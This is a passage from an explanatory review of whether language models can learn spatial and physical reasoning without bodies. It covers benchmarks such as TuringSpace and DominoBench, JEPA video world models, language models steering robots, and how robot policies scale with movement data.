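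The two explanations lead to different expectations about a system trained on video without language. If text is mainly a record of experience, enough video might replace it. Lupyan and colleagues predict that such a system could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies, understanding other people's thoughts, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. They propose comparing networks trained with and without language, which would be a much better test than any comparison between people. Even if they are right, language could be necessary but not sufficient for human-like intelligence, since everyone in their studies also had a body.

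### Growing up or scaling up

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks it isn't sufficient. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that intelligence starts with the ability to model a changing world, infer its present state and choose actions that serve one's goals. Mice can do this without language and with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Children do it before they talk, and he thinks this is partly why they learn to talk so quickly. Language then greatly extends an intelligence that is already there. Developers of language models instead start with a simple mechanism for learning patterns and hope that a world model will emerge.

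He thinks this explains why language models' abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's o1 scored among the top 0.1 per cent of American high school students on the AIME but could not play noughts and crosses successfully. A year later GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75 per cent on a contest for children of about nine. Both models are now old, and failures like these often disappear in the next version. The unevenness is better evidence than either failure, because a person who found the harder contest easy would rarely struggle with the easier one.

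Tenenbaum would use a language model only to translate between words and a probabilistic program, which represents possible states of the world and how likely they are. Suppose such a program starts out treating a jug as equally likely to be full, half full or empty. Someone says that it took both hands to lift. The language model translates this into an observation that the program gives a probability of 0.8 if the jug is full, 0.3 if half full and 0.05 if empty. The program then computes

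P(full) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 0.70.

The language model interprets the sentence, and the program does the reasoning. Tenenbaum expects that a much smaller language model would be enough to interpret sentences. The difficulty is supplying programs for everything a person might talk about. He reports that language models can increasingly help write these programs, but the approach is still limited to small prototypes.

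Tenenbaum thinks language models lack a built-in inductive bias towards modelling the world, which more video would not supply, whereas LeCun's complaint is that they lack sensory data. Tenenbaum doesn't claim an absolute ceiling, since he calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing", at least for those with a trillion dollars. Some of his evidence that language skill doesn't bring reasoning comes from small models such as GPT-2, and it looks weak given later results in mathematics. His argument about efficiency is stronger, because a mouse learns to handle its surroundings without trillions of examples. An AI system that could do the same would be most useful for physical skills, where examples are scarce.

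## How do today's models do on tests of space and physics?

A model may learn a good deal about getting a sofa round a corner by reading about people moving house. Tests of spatial and physical reasoning give some idea of how much models can learn this way. The models that score best on these tests also train on images, so a lack of images can't fully explain their failures.

### Puzzles solved with a mouse

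*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) tests spatial reasoning with 125 puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out bots. A model solves them as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking or dragging with the mouse. In one puzzle, a robot vacuum cleaner crosses a floor diagonally, one tile per turn, and bounces off the walls. The player must keep it from swallowing any toys, and on each turn can either put one toy in a basket or wait. Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, waited a turn to see how the robot would bounce. The robot was already at the edge of the floor, so it bounced onto a ball and swallowed it.

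A program generates new versions of each puzzle and checks the final state, so a model can't rely on remembered answers. Three of the authors, who had not helped to build or review the puzzles, solved 94.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1 per cent. On puzzles that unfold over time, it solved 52.0 per cent and the human players solved 94.7 per cent. Three researchers are a small and probably practised sample, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

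Some of the gap depends on how long the model thinks. Ding and colleagues ran most models at a medium thinking setting, because a person needs only about half a minute per puzzle. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2 per cent of the puzzles in a run that used one version of each. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.6 per cent at its lowest setting to 74.4 per cent at its highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly improved.

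Misreading the screen caused 57 per cent of the three strongest models' 380 classified failures, and the most common mistake was misjudging depth. For example, a model asked to rank glasses by how much water they held put the nearest glass first because it looked largest. None of the failures came from clicking in the wrong place. Seeing the result of an action often didn't help. One model straightened a crooked photo, checked it, judged it level and submitted it, though it was still three degrees off.

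These models acted and observed the results during the test, so passivity can't be the problem, but feedback only helps a system that can interpret it.

A model's expectations can also override what it is shown. In one puzzle, the task was to find the three toys directly behind a red cylinder. In its reasoning, Qwen3.8-Max, another large Chinese model, raised the possibility that a purple ball was on top of the cylinder, which it noted would make the count correct. It then rejected this because it "recalled" that toys are never stacked in such puzzles. Ding and colleagues examined 293 failures by three models whose full reasoning they could read. In 74 per cent of those failures, the model described something that was not there.

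### Learning about space from a screen

Ding and colleagues also used their puzzles for training. Their programs solved new versions and recorded 55,000 solutions as screenshots paired with the correct mouse actions. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, to predict each action from what came before it. Its success rate on the test puzzles rose from 1.6 to 33.1 per cent, slightly higher than that of Kimi K3, a model about 300 times as large.

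The test used the same 125 kinds of puzzle with different layouts and objects, so the model may partly have learned how to do those particular puzzles. Its improvement on other tests is more informative. On VSI-Bench, which covers distances, directions and sizes in videos of real rooms, its score rose from 50.5 to 60.4. Its score for pointing to a described object or an empty space in a real photograph rose from 38.3 to 58.1, although the two versions of the model generated their answers differently on that test.

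This counts against the idea that a learner needs a body to get better at spatial reasoning. The model didn't even experiment for itself. It only imitated solutions, as Lampinen and colleagues' network imitated an expert. The researchers also left its vision encoder unchanged, so the rest of the model must have learned to make better use of the visual information it already received.

The result doesn't show that acting caused the improvement, because the researchers report no comparison with a model trained on the same scenes through questions and answers. The trained model also did worst, at 16.0 per cent, on the puzzles most like pouring from a jug, in which the player has to correct each move after seeing its result. This may be because the recorded solutions contain no mistakes, so the model never saw how to recover from one. The models that predicted orbits from continuous coordinates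 had similar trouble until researchers added noise to their inputs.

### Will the ball clear the pit?

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested 30 models on still pictures of chain reactions. Someone pushes a ball, which may roll down ramps, knock over dominoes or tip a seesaw, and the model has to say which people in the picture will die. The 854 pictures form 427 pairs. The pictures in each pair differ slightly in one quantity, such as the width of a pit, and that difference determines whether one person survives.

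Small differences can matter a great deal. Suppose a solid disc starts at 1.5 grid squares a second and rolls, without slipping, down a ramp half a square high. With gravity at 9.81 squares per second squared, it reaches the bottom at

v = √(1.5² + (4/3) × 9.81 × 0.5) ≈ 2.96 squares a second.

It then comes to a pit whose far edge is half a square lower. In the time it takes to fall that far, it travels

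2.96 × √(2 × 0.5 / 9.81) ≈ 0.95 squares.

If we ignore its size, the disc clears a pit 0.75 squares wide but falls into one a full square wide. The description "The ball rolls down the ramp and jumps the pit" sounds equally plausible for both pits.

Without hints, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best model on the full set, got both pictures completely right in 40 per cent of pairs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 16 per cent. On the one person whose fate differs between the two pictures, GPT-6.1 Sol was right 75 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 61 per cent of the time. A model that gave the same answer for that person in both pictures would score 50 per cent.

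Ferrara then gave the models the deciding calculation, including speeds that a still picture cannot show. Opus 5.5's score rose to 85 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol's to 81. On a smaller set of pictures, telling Opus 5.5 only which step would decide the outcome helped much less. Replacing the picture with exact coordinates in text improved the unaided scores of three Claude models by at most six points. The models' main difficulty here was therefore working out the quantity that mattered. Misreading the picture was a smaller problem, perhaps because the scenes are flat drawings on a grid and have no depth to misjudge.

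These scores show that a fluent account of what will happen is poor evidence of a correct prediction. They don't show that models lack a physical intuition people have, because Ferrara did not measure how well people do, and few people could tell by eye whether a ball will clear a pit a quarter of a square wider.

### Photographs and real rooms

People have a clearer advantage when the question is about an everyday scene. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 questions about real photographs and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stopped running after a bus. Twenty people answered 93.1 per cent correctly. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra at its highest thinking setting, scored 53.6 per cent. Without the images it scored 6.6 per cent, so it could rarely guess the answer from the wording.

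Guo and colleagues chose their questions in a way that favours people. They started with 3,466 and kept only those on which every reviewer agreed, which removed many that people would have got wrong. The models' low scores are still striking because the questions need no specialist knowledge. However, the low scores are not specific to physics, as most models did worst on questions about people's intentions and social roles, where GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 per cent.

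Models did considerably better with software that let them crop, enlarge and re-examine the images. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 per cent on a subset of the questions. Across four combinations of software and model, the models made fewer mistakes about objects and sizes and overlooked fewer clues. But they mistook things that overlapped in the picture for things at the same depth almost as often as before (101 times, down from 102). Misjudged depth was also the most common problem in TuringSpace, so the weakness doesn't seem specific to one test.

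SFI-Bench tests whether models can tell where things are and what they are for. Its 1,555 multiple-choice questions are about videos of 134 real interiors (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*). A model might have to work out which remote control belongs to which television. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 73.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The hardest task was counting objects that meet given conditions, such as finding the largest number of bottles of the same brand on a cabinet.

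Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5 write detailed descriptions of the videos and answer the questions from those descriptions alone. Its scores on the two kinds of question about spatial layout fell from above 80 per cent to 52 and 55 per cent, while its counting score hardly changed. This supports Browning and LeCun's point that ordinary descriptions leave out much of the spatial information in a scene. However, Ferrara's coordinates, which were also text, left out very little.

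In another experiment, shuffling the video frames barely changed GPT-5's score (75.5 per cent before and 75.0 after). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not build up a map over time as people do. It could also mean that order matters little for these questions, since the furniture doesn't move.

### How fast is the gap closing?

Guo and colleagues tested successive versions of several models on the same questions, which gives a rough measure of progress:

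| Model line | Score (%) by version, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 30.0 (5.6), 31.2 (6), 46.6 (6.1) |
| Claude Opus | 23.5 (4.8), 30.5 (5), 44.6 (5.5) |
| Gemini Flash | 32.6 (3.5), 31.9 (3.6), 39.8 (3.7), 41.6 (3.8) |

All three lines improved. The gap between the Sol models and the human score shrank by about a quarter, from 63.1 to 46.5 points. OpenAI released the earlier GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so this took less than nine months. If the gap kept shrinking by a quarter every nine months, GPT-6 Astra's remaining 39.5 points would fall below 5 in about five years. This estimate is rough because nearly all of the Sol models' improvement came in a single step.

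Progress on DominoBench was less even. Among the Sol models, GPT-5.6 got 13 per cent of pairs completely right and GPT-6.1 got 40 per cent. But Claude Opus 5.5 and the much older Opus 4.1 both got 16 per cent, although the Opus line improved a lot on everyday scenes. A model can therefore get better in general without getting better at predicting chain reactions. The improvements so far look more like evidence of a delay than of an absolute ceiling, but they don't show how long the delay will last.

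### Predicting a summary of the video

LeCun's remedy is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns from video by predicting a summary of the missing parts rather than every missing pixel. V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is the best-known example. Its training repeats four steps.

1. A program hides large parts of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers, its embedding.
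3. A second network, the predictor, uses these embeddings to predict the embeddings of the hidden patches.
4. The program compares the predictions with the embeddings that a copy of the encoder produces when it sees the whole clip, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.9) for a patch and the copy gives (0.3, 0.7), the error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Real embeddings have many more numbers. The error compares embeddings rather than pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable detail such as flickering leaves.

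The networks could cheat by giving every patch the same embedding. The predictor would then always be right, and the encoder would have learned nothing. To discourage this, the program doesn't train the copy directly. It moves each of the copy's weights slowly towards the encoder's,

new copy weight = 0.999 × old copy weight + 0.001 × encoder weight,

where the exact proportions vary. This usually works in practice, though nothing in the formula guarantees it.

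After training on a million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 was good at recognising movement. With a small classifier added, it identified 77.3 per cent of actions in a standard collection of short clips, where the difference between two actions may be whether someone moves an object or only pretends to. Assran's team then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video, and it could plan how to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen. These results don't show whether V-JEPA 2 would do better than a language model on puzzles like those in TuringSpace.

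### Noticing impossible events

Psychologists test babies' understanding of objects by checking whether they look longer at impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, than at possible ones. Researchers can test a video model in a similar way by showing it two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible, and measuring its prediction error on each. The model passes if its error is larger on the impossible clip.

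In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues tried this with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. It picked out the impossible clip 98 per cent of the time on the IntPhys test, but only 62 per cent on another, where guessing gives 50. Models that predicted pixels, and multimodal language models, scored closer to chance. The comparison with pixel prediction supports LeCun's preference for predicting summaries. The comparison with language models is less fair, because they had to answer in words while the researchers inferred V-JEPA's choice from its prediction error. A language model might have internal information about the impossible event but fail to use it in its answer.

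The high score on IntPhys did not carry over to harder scenes. Later that year, Florian Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2, which has more complex and varied settings. Most of the models they tested scored near chance, while people were almost perfect. Models can learn some physical regularities from watching video, but as of 2025 this had not taught them to reliably tell possible events from impossible ones.

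### Imagining the results of actions

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned by watching, so the predictor needs further training before it can be used to choose actions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained much larger predictors for this purpose on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours that also contained the robots' actions. They used a later version of the encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and kept it fixed.

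The predictor receives embeddings of recent camera frames, the robot's position and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. It can use that prediction as part of its next input, and so imagine several steps ahead. To plan, the system gets a photograph of the desired result and looks for the sequence of actions a whose imagined outcome ẑ(a) is closest to the photograph's embedding z:

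a* = the sequence a that minimises |ẑ(a) − z|.

It tries many random sequences, keeps the best ones, tries new sequences similar to those, and repeats. In most of the tests, it then carried out one action, observed the result, and planned again.

Zholus and colleagues trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights and found a scaling law for their prediction error L,

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

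where C is the amount of computing used in training and the other letters are fitted constants. When the researchers fitted this formula to the smaller models, it predicted the errors of the two largest ones better than an ordinary power law did. On real robot recordings E was about 0.218. At 10²² arithmetic operations, the fit gives an error of about 0.23, so more computing could remove very little of it.

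E fell when the researchers changed the last phase of training to have the models imagine ten steps ahead instead of two and to include some sharper images. So E was a limit for one way of training, not an absolute ceiling on what a model could learn from the recordings.

In simulated kitchens, models gained abilities in a plausible order. They could move the arm to a target at around 10²⁰ operations, and do so while holding an object at around 3 × 10²⁰. They learned to reach around an obstacle at between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and could push an object towards a target only from about 10²². Larger models also generally did better on a real robot arm, though even the largest failed most of its attempts to pick up an object and place it elsewhere.

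These results show that more computing improves this kind of world model, but they don't show that it understands space better than GPT-6 Astra does, because the two have no test in common. RoboJEPA can't answer questions about a parked car because it has no language. It also needed many hours of recorded robot actions, so its planning ability doesn't come from ordinary video alone.

### Do video generators pass where language models fail?

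Video generators must produce plausible changes from one frame to the next, so they might have learned physics that language models lack. *WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this idea for its 36,076 multiple-choice questions, which are based on generated videos. A video generator called Wan2.2 made the videos from a starting picture and a description of an action. Some questions asked which picture showed the result of an action, and others asked which action had caused a change. People answered 92.3 per cent correctly, while GPT-5.4, the best of 38 multimodal language models, answered 65.8 per cent correctly.

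The generator's own videos supplied the correct answers to most of the questions, so its success was built in and doesn't show that it passed a test the language models failed. It also only had to produce one plausible outcome, whereas a language model had to recognise the right outcome among three wrong ones. Fan and colleagues checked the videos for quality, so we can't tell from the final set how often the generator got the physics wrong. The high human score does suggest that most of the events in the final set made sense to people.

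A fairer test would show both kinds of model new recordings of real events and ask each to choose between the same possible outcomes. Researchers would still need a way to get a choice from a system that outputs video.

The generated videos were useful for training. A small language model that started near chance, at 26.4 per cent, reached 89.3 per cent on new questions after training on 22,728 examples. It did almost as well in two kinds of scene absent from the training data. But when Fan and colleagues altered the starting picture while keeping the action the same, it scored only 38.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 did much better on these altered questions, with 62.7 per cent when the layout changed and 95.5 per cent when only the appearance did. The small model had apparently learned what usually follows an action but relied too little on the details of the particular scene.

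The type of video mattered too. Training on about 2,000 questions about passive events, such as objects falling, lowered the model's score by 10.2 points on a separate test about the results of people's actions. Training on questions about someone handling objects raised it by 8.1 points. Both sets of videos came from the same generator, and the model only watched them. It needed examples of actions to improve, but could learn from them without acting itself.

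### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is building world models on the JEPA principle. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the company raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round. The funding shows that investors think the idea is promising, but it isn't evidence that it works.

There is much less technical evidence. LeCun told an audience in Paris that AMI's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen, but The Next Web reports no supporting scores. V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA both came from Meta, so they support the approach but are not the new company's achievements. LeCun expects world models to be used first in industry, such as for controlling factories and engines. Success there would be valuable, but a factory is far more predictable than a kitchen, so scores on IntPhys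 2 would be a better guide to whether AMI's models have the common sense he describes.

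## Can language models control robots, and how much robot data is needed?

A language model can control a robot at several levels. Anthropic has had models set the torque of each motor, write the code for a controller, and give high-level instructions to a robot policy. A robot policy is a separate model, trained on robot or human movement data, that turns observations and instructions into actions. Many recent experiments use a level in between, where the language model chooses the next position of the robot's hand and ordinary software calculates how to turn the joints.

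### Four models at the controls

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon steer simulated robots through the tasks in the RoboColiseum benchmark. The models had no robot training for these tasks, although their general training may have included some robot data.

Suppose the task is to pick up a red block. The model receives pictures from the robot's cameras, the measured positions of its arms and grippers, and a short history of what the model has already tried. It can also request depth measurements. It outputs its next goal, the positions the hand should move to, whether the gripper should open or close, and a prediction of what the cameras will show afterwards. A program checks whether the arm can reach those positions. If not, the program sends back the reasons and the model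 makes a new plan. Otherwise the program moves the arm for a limited time, then sends back new pictures and any difference between the requested and actual movement. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of steps.

The simulated robot waits while the model thinks. On ten simple tasks, mostly picking up a named object, GPT-6 Astra took 32.5 minutes on average.

RoboColiseum gives partial credit for completed steps. These are the scores in per cent, with four leading robot policies for comparison:

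| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 |
| Paimon (policy) | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (policy) | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
| DM0.5 (policy) | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 (policy) | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 |

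Three of the four general-purpose models beat every listed policy at following instructions and at spatial reasoning. (Gemini 4 Argon ran at a lower thinking setting because it was too slow at the higher one.) All four did much worse than the policies at manipulation. The policies' scores come from the public leaderboard and reflect their own training and settings, so the results compare the systems as people use them and don't isolate the effect of training.

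All four models scored between 67 and 100 per cent at stacking blocks, but zero at stacking bowls. They evidently knew what stacking is, but a gripper has to hold a bowl by its rim, and the models kept missing the rim until they ran out of steps. On other tasks, they scored between 68 and 86 per cent at opening a door, at most 24 per cent at pouring out a workpiece, and at most 7 per cent at continuous sorting.

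Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a poor grasp of affordances, or how an object's shape lets someone hold or use it. Given the original instruction to hold a pot, GPT-6 Astra lined up its grippers badly. After the researchers added written advice on how to grasp it, the model took the pot by both handles and held it more steadily. This is only one case, but it suggests that part of the problem is that the model lacked, or failed to use, knowledge that text can convey. When the robot had human-like hands with 20 finger joints each, GPT-6 Astra never got a stable grip on a bowl, even when it was given the positions of the fingers and palms.

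The software connecting the model to the robot also affects performance. Without a description of the gripper's shape, GPT-6 Astra completed seven of the ten simple tasks instead of nine, and made about three times as many planning decisions. The researchers ran each task only once, so the two extra failures could be due to chance, but the increase in planning decisions is less likely to be.

### The same model on real robots

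On a real ARX Lift2 robot, GPT-6 Astra picked up cups and stacked blocks using cameras alone. It folded a towel only after Huang and colleagues added depth measurements, and it never finished folding a garment that needed several folds.

Showing the model how to do a task can help a great deal. In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) put recorded demonstrations into GPT-6 Astra's input without changing its weights. Each record contained a short movement and pictures from before and after it. The model had to use a real Franka arm to put a peg in a hole, fold a towel and build a small bridge. Its average score, which gives credit for partial success, was 14 out of 100 with no demonstrations, 63 with one and 79 with three. Each task had only five trials per condition, and even with three demonstrations, the model fully inserted the peg in only two of the five.

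The model also tended to copy the demonstrations too closely. It scored 100 on the towel used in them and 90 on an unfamiliar one, but only 40 on a larger towel, which needed bigger movements to reach the same goal.

Language models can sometimes control a robot's movements precisely. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, GPT-6 Astra missed the slot when inserting a coin and then couldn't pick the coin up again. But when Liu and colleagues gave a language model one demonstration of a similar simulated task, it scored an average of 78 over 50 layouts, while none of the robot policies they compared scored above 19. In one successful attempt, the model used the wrist camera to detect that the coin was slightly to one side of the slot, then corrected its position by a few millimetres. The two teams used different software, so the demonstration may not explain the whole difference. One demonstration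 also raised the model's score for building a tower from 16 to 100, but lowered its score for classifying objects from 100 to 71.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests on eight kinds of real robot, this time with written guidance but no demonstrations. The model succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up a rigid object and place it elsewhere. It succeeded in two of four attempts to fold cloth, all on one robot, and in none of 11 attempts, across three robots, to insert a plug. If its success rate with plugs were 24 per cent, it would fail all 11 attempts about one time in 20, so the result shows that the model is bad at inserting plugs but not that it can't do it.

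GPT-6 Astra did show some initiative when one gripper held a flower above a vase and that arm's camera could not see the opening. The model moved the other arm until its camera could see the vase, then inserted the flower. Robot policies have little chance to learn this from demonstrations, because human operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes and have no reason to move a camera.

In simulation, the same researchers gave the model demonstrations and up to ten times the standard limit on steps. It then succeeded in 81.9 per cent of attempts on RoboDojo, a demanding set of tasks for a two-armed robot. That was roughly three times its success rate at the standard limit, so much of its failure there came from running out of chances to correct mistakes. But these longer attempts took more than three hours on average. A real robot can damage itself or its surroundings in that time,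 and some mistakes can't be corrected. In one simulated attempt to pour liquid into a cup, the cup tipped over early on. The model set it upright and kept pouring, but couldn't recover the spilled liquid.

In these tests, GPT-6 Astra began each attempt with the same notes and weights, so it learned nothing from the previous one. The child learning to pour from a jug also spills water, but she uses what she learned in her next attempt.

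One obvious remedy is to combine the two kinds of system, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also compared ways of doing this on RoboDojo. Alone, a robot policy called π0.5 succeeded in 6.9 per cent of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 15.6 per cent. When the policy proposed movements and the language model reviewed them four at a time, success rose to 25.8 per cent, and adding demonstrations raised it to 54.2 per cent. When the policy carried out the language model's goals without review, the success rate was only 5.8 per cent. Combining the two therefore helped only when the language model checked the movements, which takes a lot of computing. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 50 RoboDojo attempts used 625 million tokens with a policy's help and 1.13 billion without.

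### How a robot policy is built

Many robot policies start from a multimodal model, which roboticists usually call a vision-language model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a typical design. Qwen3-VL, an already trained multimodal model, receives camera images and an instruction. A second, smaller network uses Qwen3-VL's internal activity and the robot's current position to produce a short sequence of movements.

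These movements are continuous numbers, not tokens. The second network generates them much as a diffusion model generates a picture, turning random noise into a usable movement in five steps. If the right movement is 3 centimetres and the noise is −1, five equal steps give −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.

Most of Xiaomi's training data came from people, who recorded over 100,000 hours of movement while doing everyday tasks with handheld grippers fitted with cameras. Another AI model described how the scene changed in each short segment, and the policy learned to produce the movements that would cause the described change. The policy then trained on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from robots, paired with ordinary commands.

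Xiaomi's researchers measured the value of the first stage by varying its length up to about 20,000 hours and keeping the second stage the same. They tested the resulting policies on real robots in unfamiliar surroundings, with four tasks, including putting away shoes and packing a bag. The policy succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts without the first stage, 53 per cent with about 2,500 hours of it, and 75 per cent with 20,000. On the shoe task, success rose from zero to 75 per cent, so without the first stage, what Qwen3-VL had learned from text and pictures was not enough, even after some robot training.

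This comparison doesn't show how much the text and pictures contributed, because every version started from Qwen3-VL. Other comparisons suggest that general visual pretraining is not always the best preparation for movement. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found that policies did better when they learned their visual representation together with the actions than when they used a fixed one from a network trained for another purpose. Learning to predict what happens next also helped. In a small controlled test, a policy trained only to predict actions succeeded in 2.1 per cent of attempts in altered scenes, compared with 27.2 per cent for one that also predicted a summary of the next few video frames. This supports LeCun's case for world models, though only for robots.

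Some tests can hide such differences. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) notes that models without large-scale robot pretraining match or outperform those with it on standard tests, whose scenes resemble the training data. The benefit of pretraining appears in unfamiliar conditions.

Robot policies also seem to lose, or fail to use, much of the general ability that language models have. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reported the first published tests of GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. Without demonstrations, the model succeeded in 22.5 per cent of attempts, about three percentage points more than the best public policy. GPT-6 Astra did better with open-ended instructions and unfamiliar conditions, while the policy did better on precise and long tasks. On a RoboDojo task that involves solving an equation, GPT-6 Astra scored 40 out of 100 and four leading policies scored zero.

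### What more hours buy

Policies improve as they get more movement data, as they should if a shortage of it is the problem. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a policy that predicts how the scene should look a moment later, then works out the movement that would produce that change. Its developers at the robot maker AgiBot tested it on 100 real tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and lighting, without extra training for any task. Success rose from 17.1 per cent with 300 hours of training data to 44.1 per cent with 30,000. On a second type of robot, which supplied less than 2 per cent of the data, success rose from 13.4 to 31.1 per cent, so most of the improvement must have come from recordings of other machines.

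The first robot gained 27 percentage points from a hundredfold increase in data, or 13.5 points for each tenfold increase. If that continued, reaching 90 per cent would take another 3.4 tenfold increases, to about 75 million hours. Ten thousand robots working day and night would need about ten months to record that much. The estimate is very rough, because it uses only the first and last measurements, and gains usually shrink as success approaches 100 per cent. But it shows that the answer depends on how much an hour of data costs.

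First-person video of people using their hands is much cheaper than robot data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, collected 50,000 hours of it, with estimates of how the hands moved, and trained policies on different amounts. Each policy then trained on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks. Success S in per cent roughly followed a simple scaling law,

S = a + b log₁₀ H,

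where H is the number of hours of human video and a and b are fitted constants. In familiar scenes, success rose from 69.5 per cent with no human video to 80.0 per cent with 10,000 hours, and b was 4.4, so each tenfold increase added 4.4 points. When the backgrounds and table surfaces were new, b was 15.9.

A change of design made a bigger difference in familiar scenes than all of that video. Ma and colleagues built a second version that described hand positions differently and let the policy use its own prediction of the coming video when choosing a movement. In familiar scenes, it succeeded in 87.9 per cent of attempts with no human video, and adding 50,000 hours hardly changed this. With new backgrounds, however, the same 50,000 hours raised its success from 29.2 to 73.2 per cent. Human video apparently did little to teach the tasks but made the policies much less dependent on the scene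 in which they had learned them.

The effect also appeared on a real robot. Ma and colleagues trained two policies on 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as stacking paper cups, then tested them with a different tablecloth or different lighting. The policy trained without human video succeeded in one of 40 attempts, and the one trained with it succeeded in 27. The gain was smaller when the training data included no demonstrations of the tasks. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 real tasks from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent.

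Training on video helped much less when the policy didn't learn the person's hand movements. In one test with 1,000 hours of video, a policy trained only to predict the next frames later succeeded in 13.0 per cent of attempts with new backgrounds. A policy that also learned to predict the hand movements in about half of the video succeeded in 34.8 per cent. Neither policy acted while training on the video, so the result agrees with the earlier evidence that a learner can get a lot from other people's actions if it has a record of them.

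Hours are a poor unit for comparing data, though. From 500 hours upwards, human video prepared policies to control robots better than the same number of hours of robot recordings did. Even 1,000 hours of human video worked better than 5,000 hours of robot data. Variety is a likely reason, since people handle many more objects in many more places than laboratory robots do.

How researchers record movement also matters. Text from any source uses much the same symbols, but two datasets may describe the same movement with different numbers because they measure it from different reference points. When Ma and colleagues converted 1,000 hours of video from four sources to a common system, the success rate with new backgrounds rose from 43.2 to 52.2 per cent without any new data. A dataset's total hours may also include altered copies of the same video. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* describes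 a collection of 38,100 hours, of which about 24,800 came from replacing the human arms in some 1,900 hours of video with 15 kinds of robot arm.

### The price of precision

Plugs and pegs are difficult for a different reason. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations a simulated robot arm needs to insert a peg into a hole as the gap between them shrinks. Let P be the gap in millimetres and N the number of demonstrations. For a fixed success rate, they found

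log₂ N = m / (P − c) + n,

where m, n and c are fitted constants. (Base 2 is the one that their fitted numbers imply.) For a success rate of 70 per cent, m was 14.95, n was 7.55 and c was 2.35 millimetres. The formula then gives about 700 demonstrations for a gap of 10 millimetres, 9,400 for 5 millimetres and 100,000 for 4 millimetres. At 3 millimetres it gives 1.6 billion, and at 2.35 no number would be enough.

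The larger figures extrapolate far beyond the few hundred to few thousand demonstrations that Xu and colleagues typically used, so they are unreliable. But the formula describes what looks very much like an absolute ceiling on precision, at a level people easily exceed when they plug in a lamp.

This ceiling depends on the set-up, however. When Xu and colleagues removed the camera on the robot's wrist, the limit c worsened to 3.85 millimetres. When they changed the demonstrations, it improved to 1.27 millimetres. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that paused at the hole to make two extra corrections, so nearly identical pictures could come before different movements, and the learner could not tell which to copy. The new program went straight for the hole. With a gap of 5 millimetres, it failed about half the time, compared with about 2 per cent for the cautious program,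 but its successful attempts were better for training the learner.

Getting this improvement by collecting more of the same data would have been extremely expensive. Xu and colleagues also studied only learning by imitation. Engineers have long achieved high precision without demonstrations, by calculating a robot's movements and forces from exact models. A language model could hand the last few millimetres to a controller that works this way, much as it hands long multiplications to a calculator, at least where someone has built the exact model it needs.

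### Missing data or a missing method?

These results could mean that robots are roughly where language models were before the internet supplied trillions of words. Three separate projects found that success rises steadily with more movement data, and none reported a plateau in unfamiliar surroundings. In *GE-Act 2.0*, skills with more training data tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.80). Common skills may also be easier, so this doesn't prove that more data caused the higher success rates, but it is what one would expect if robots mainly lacked data.

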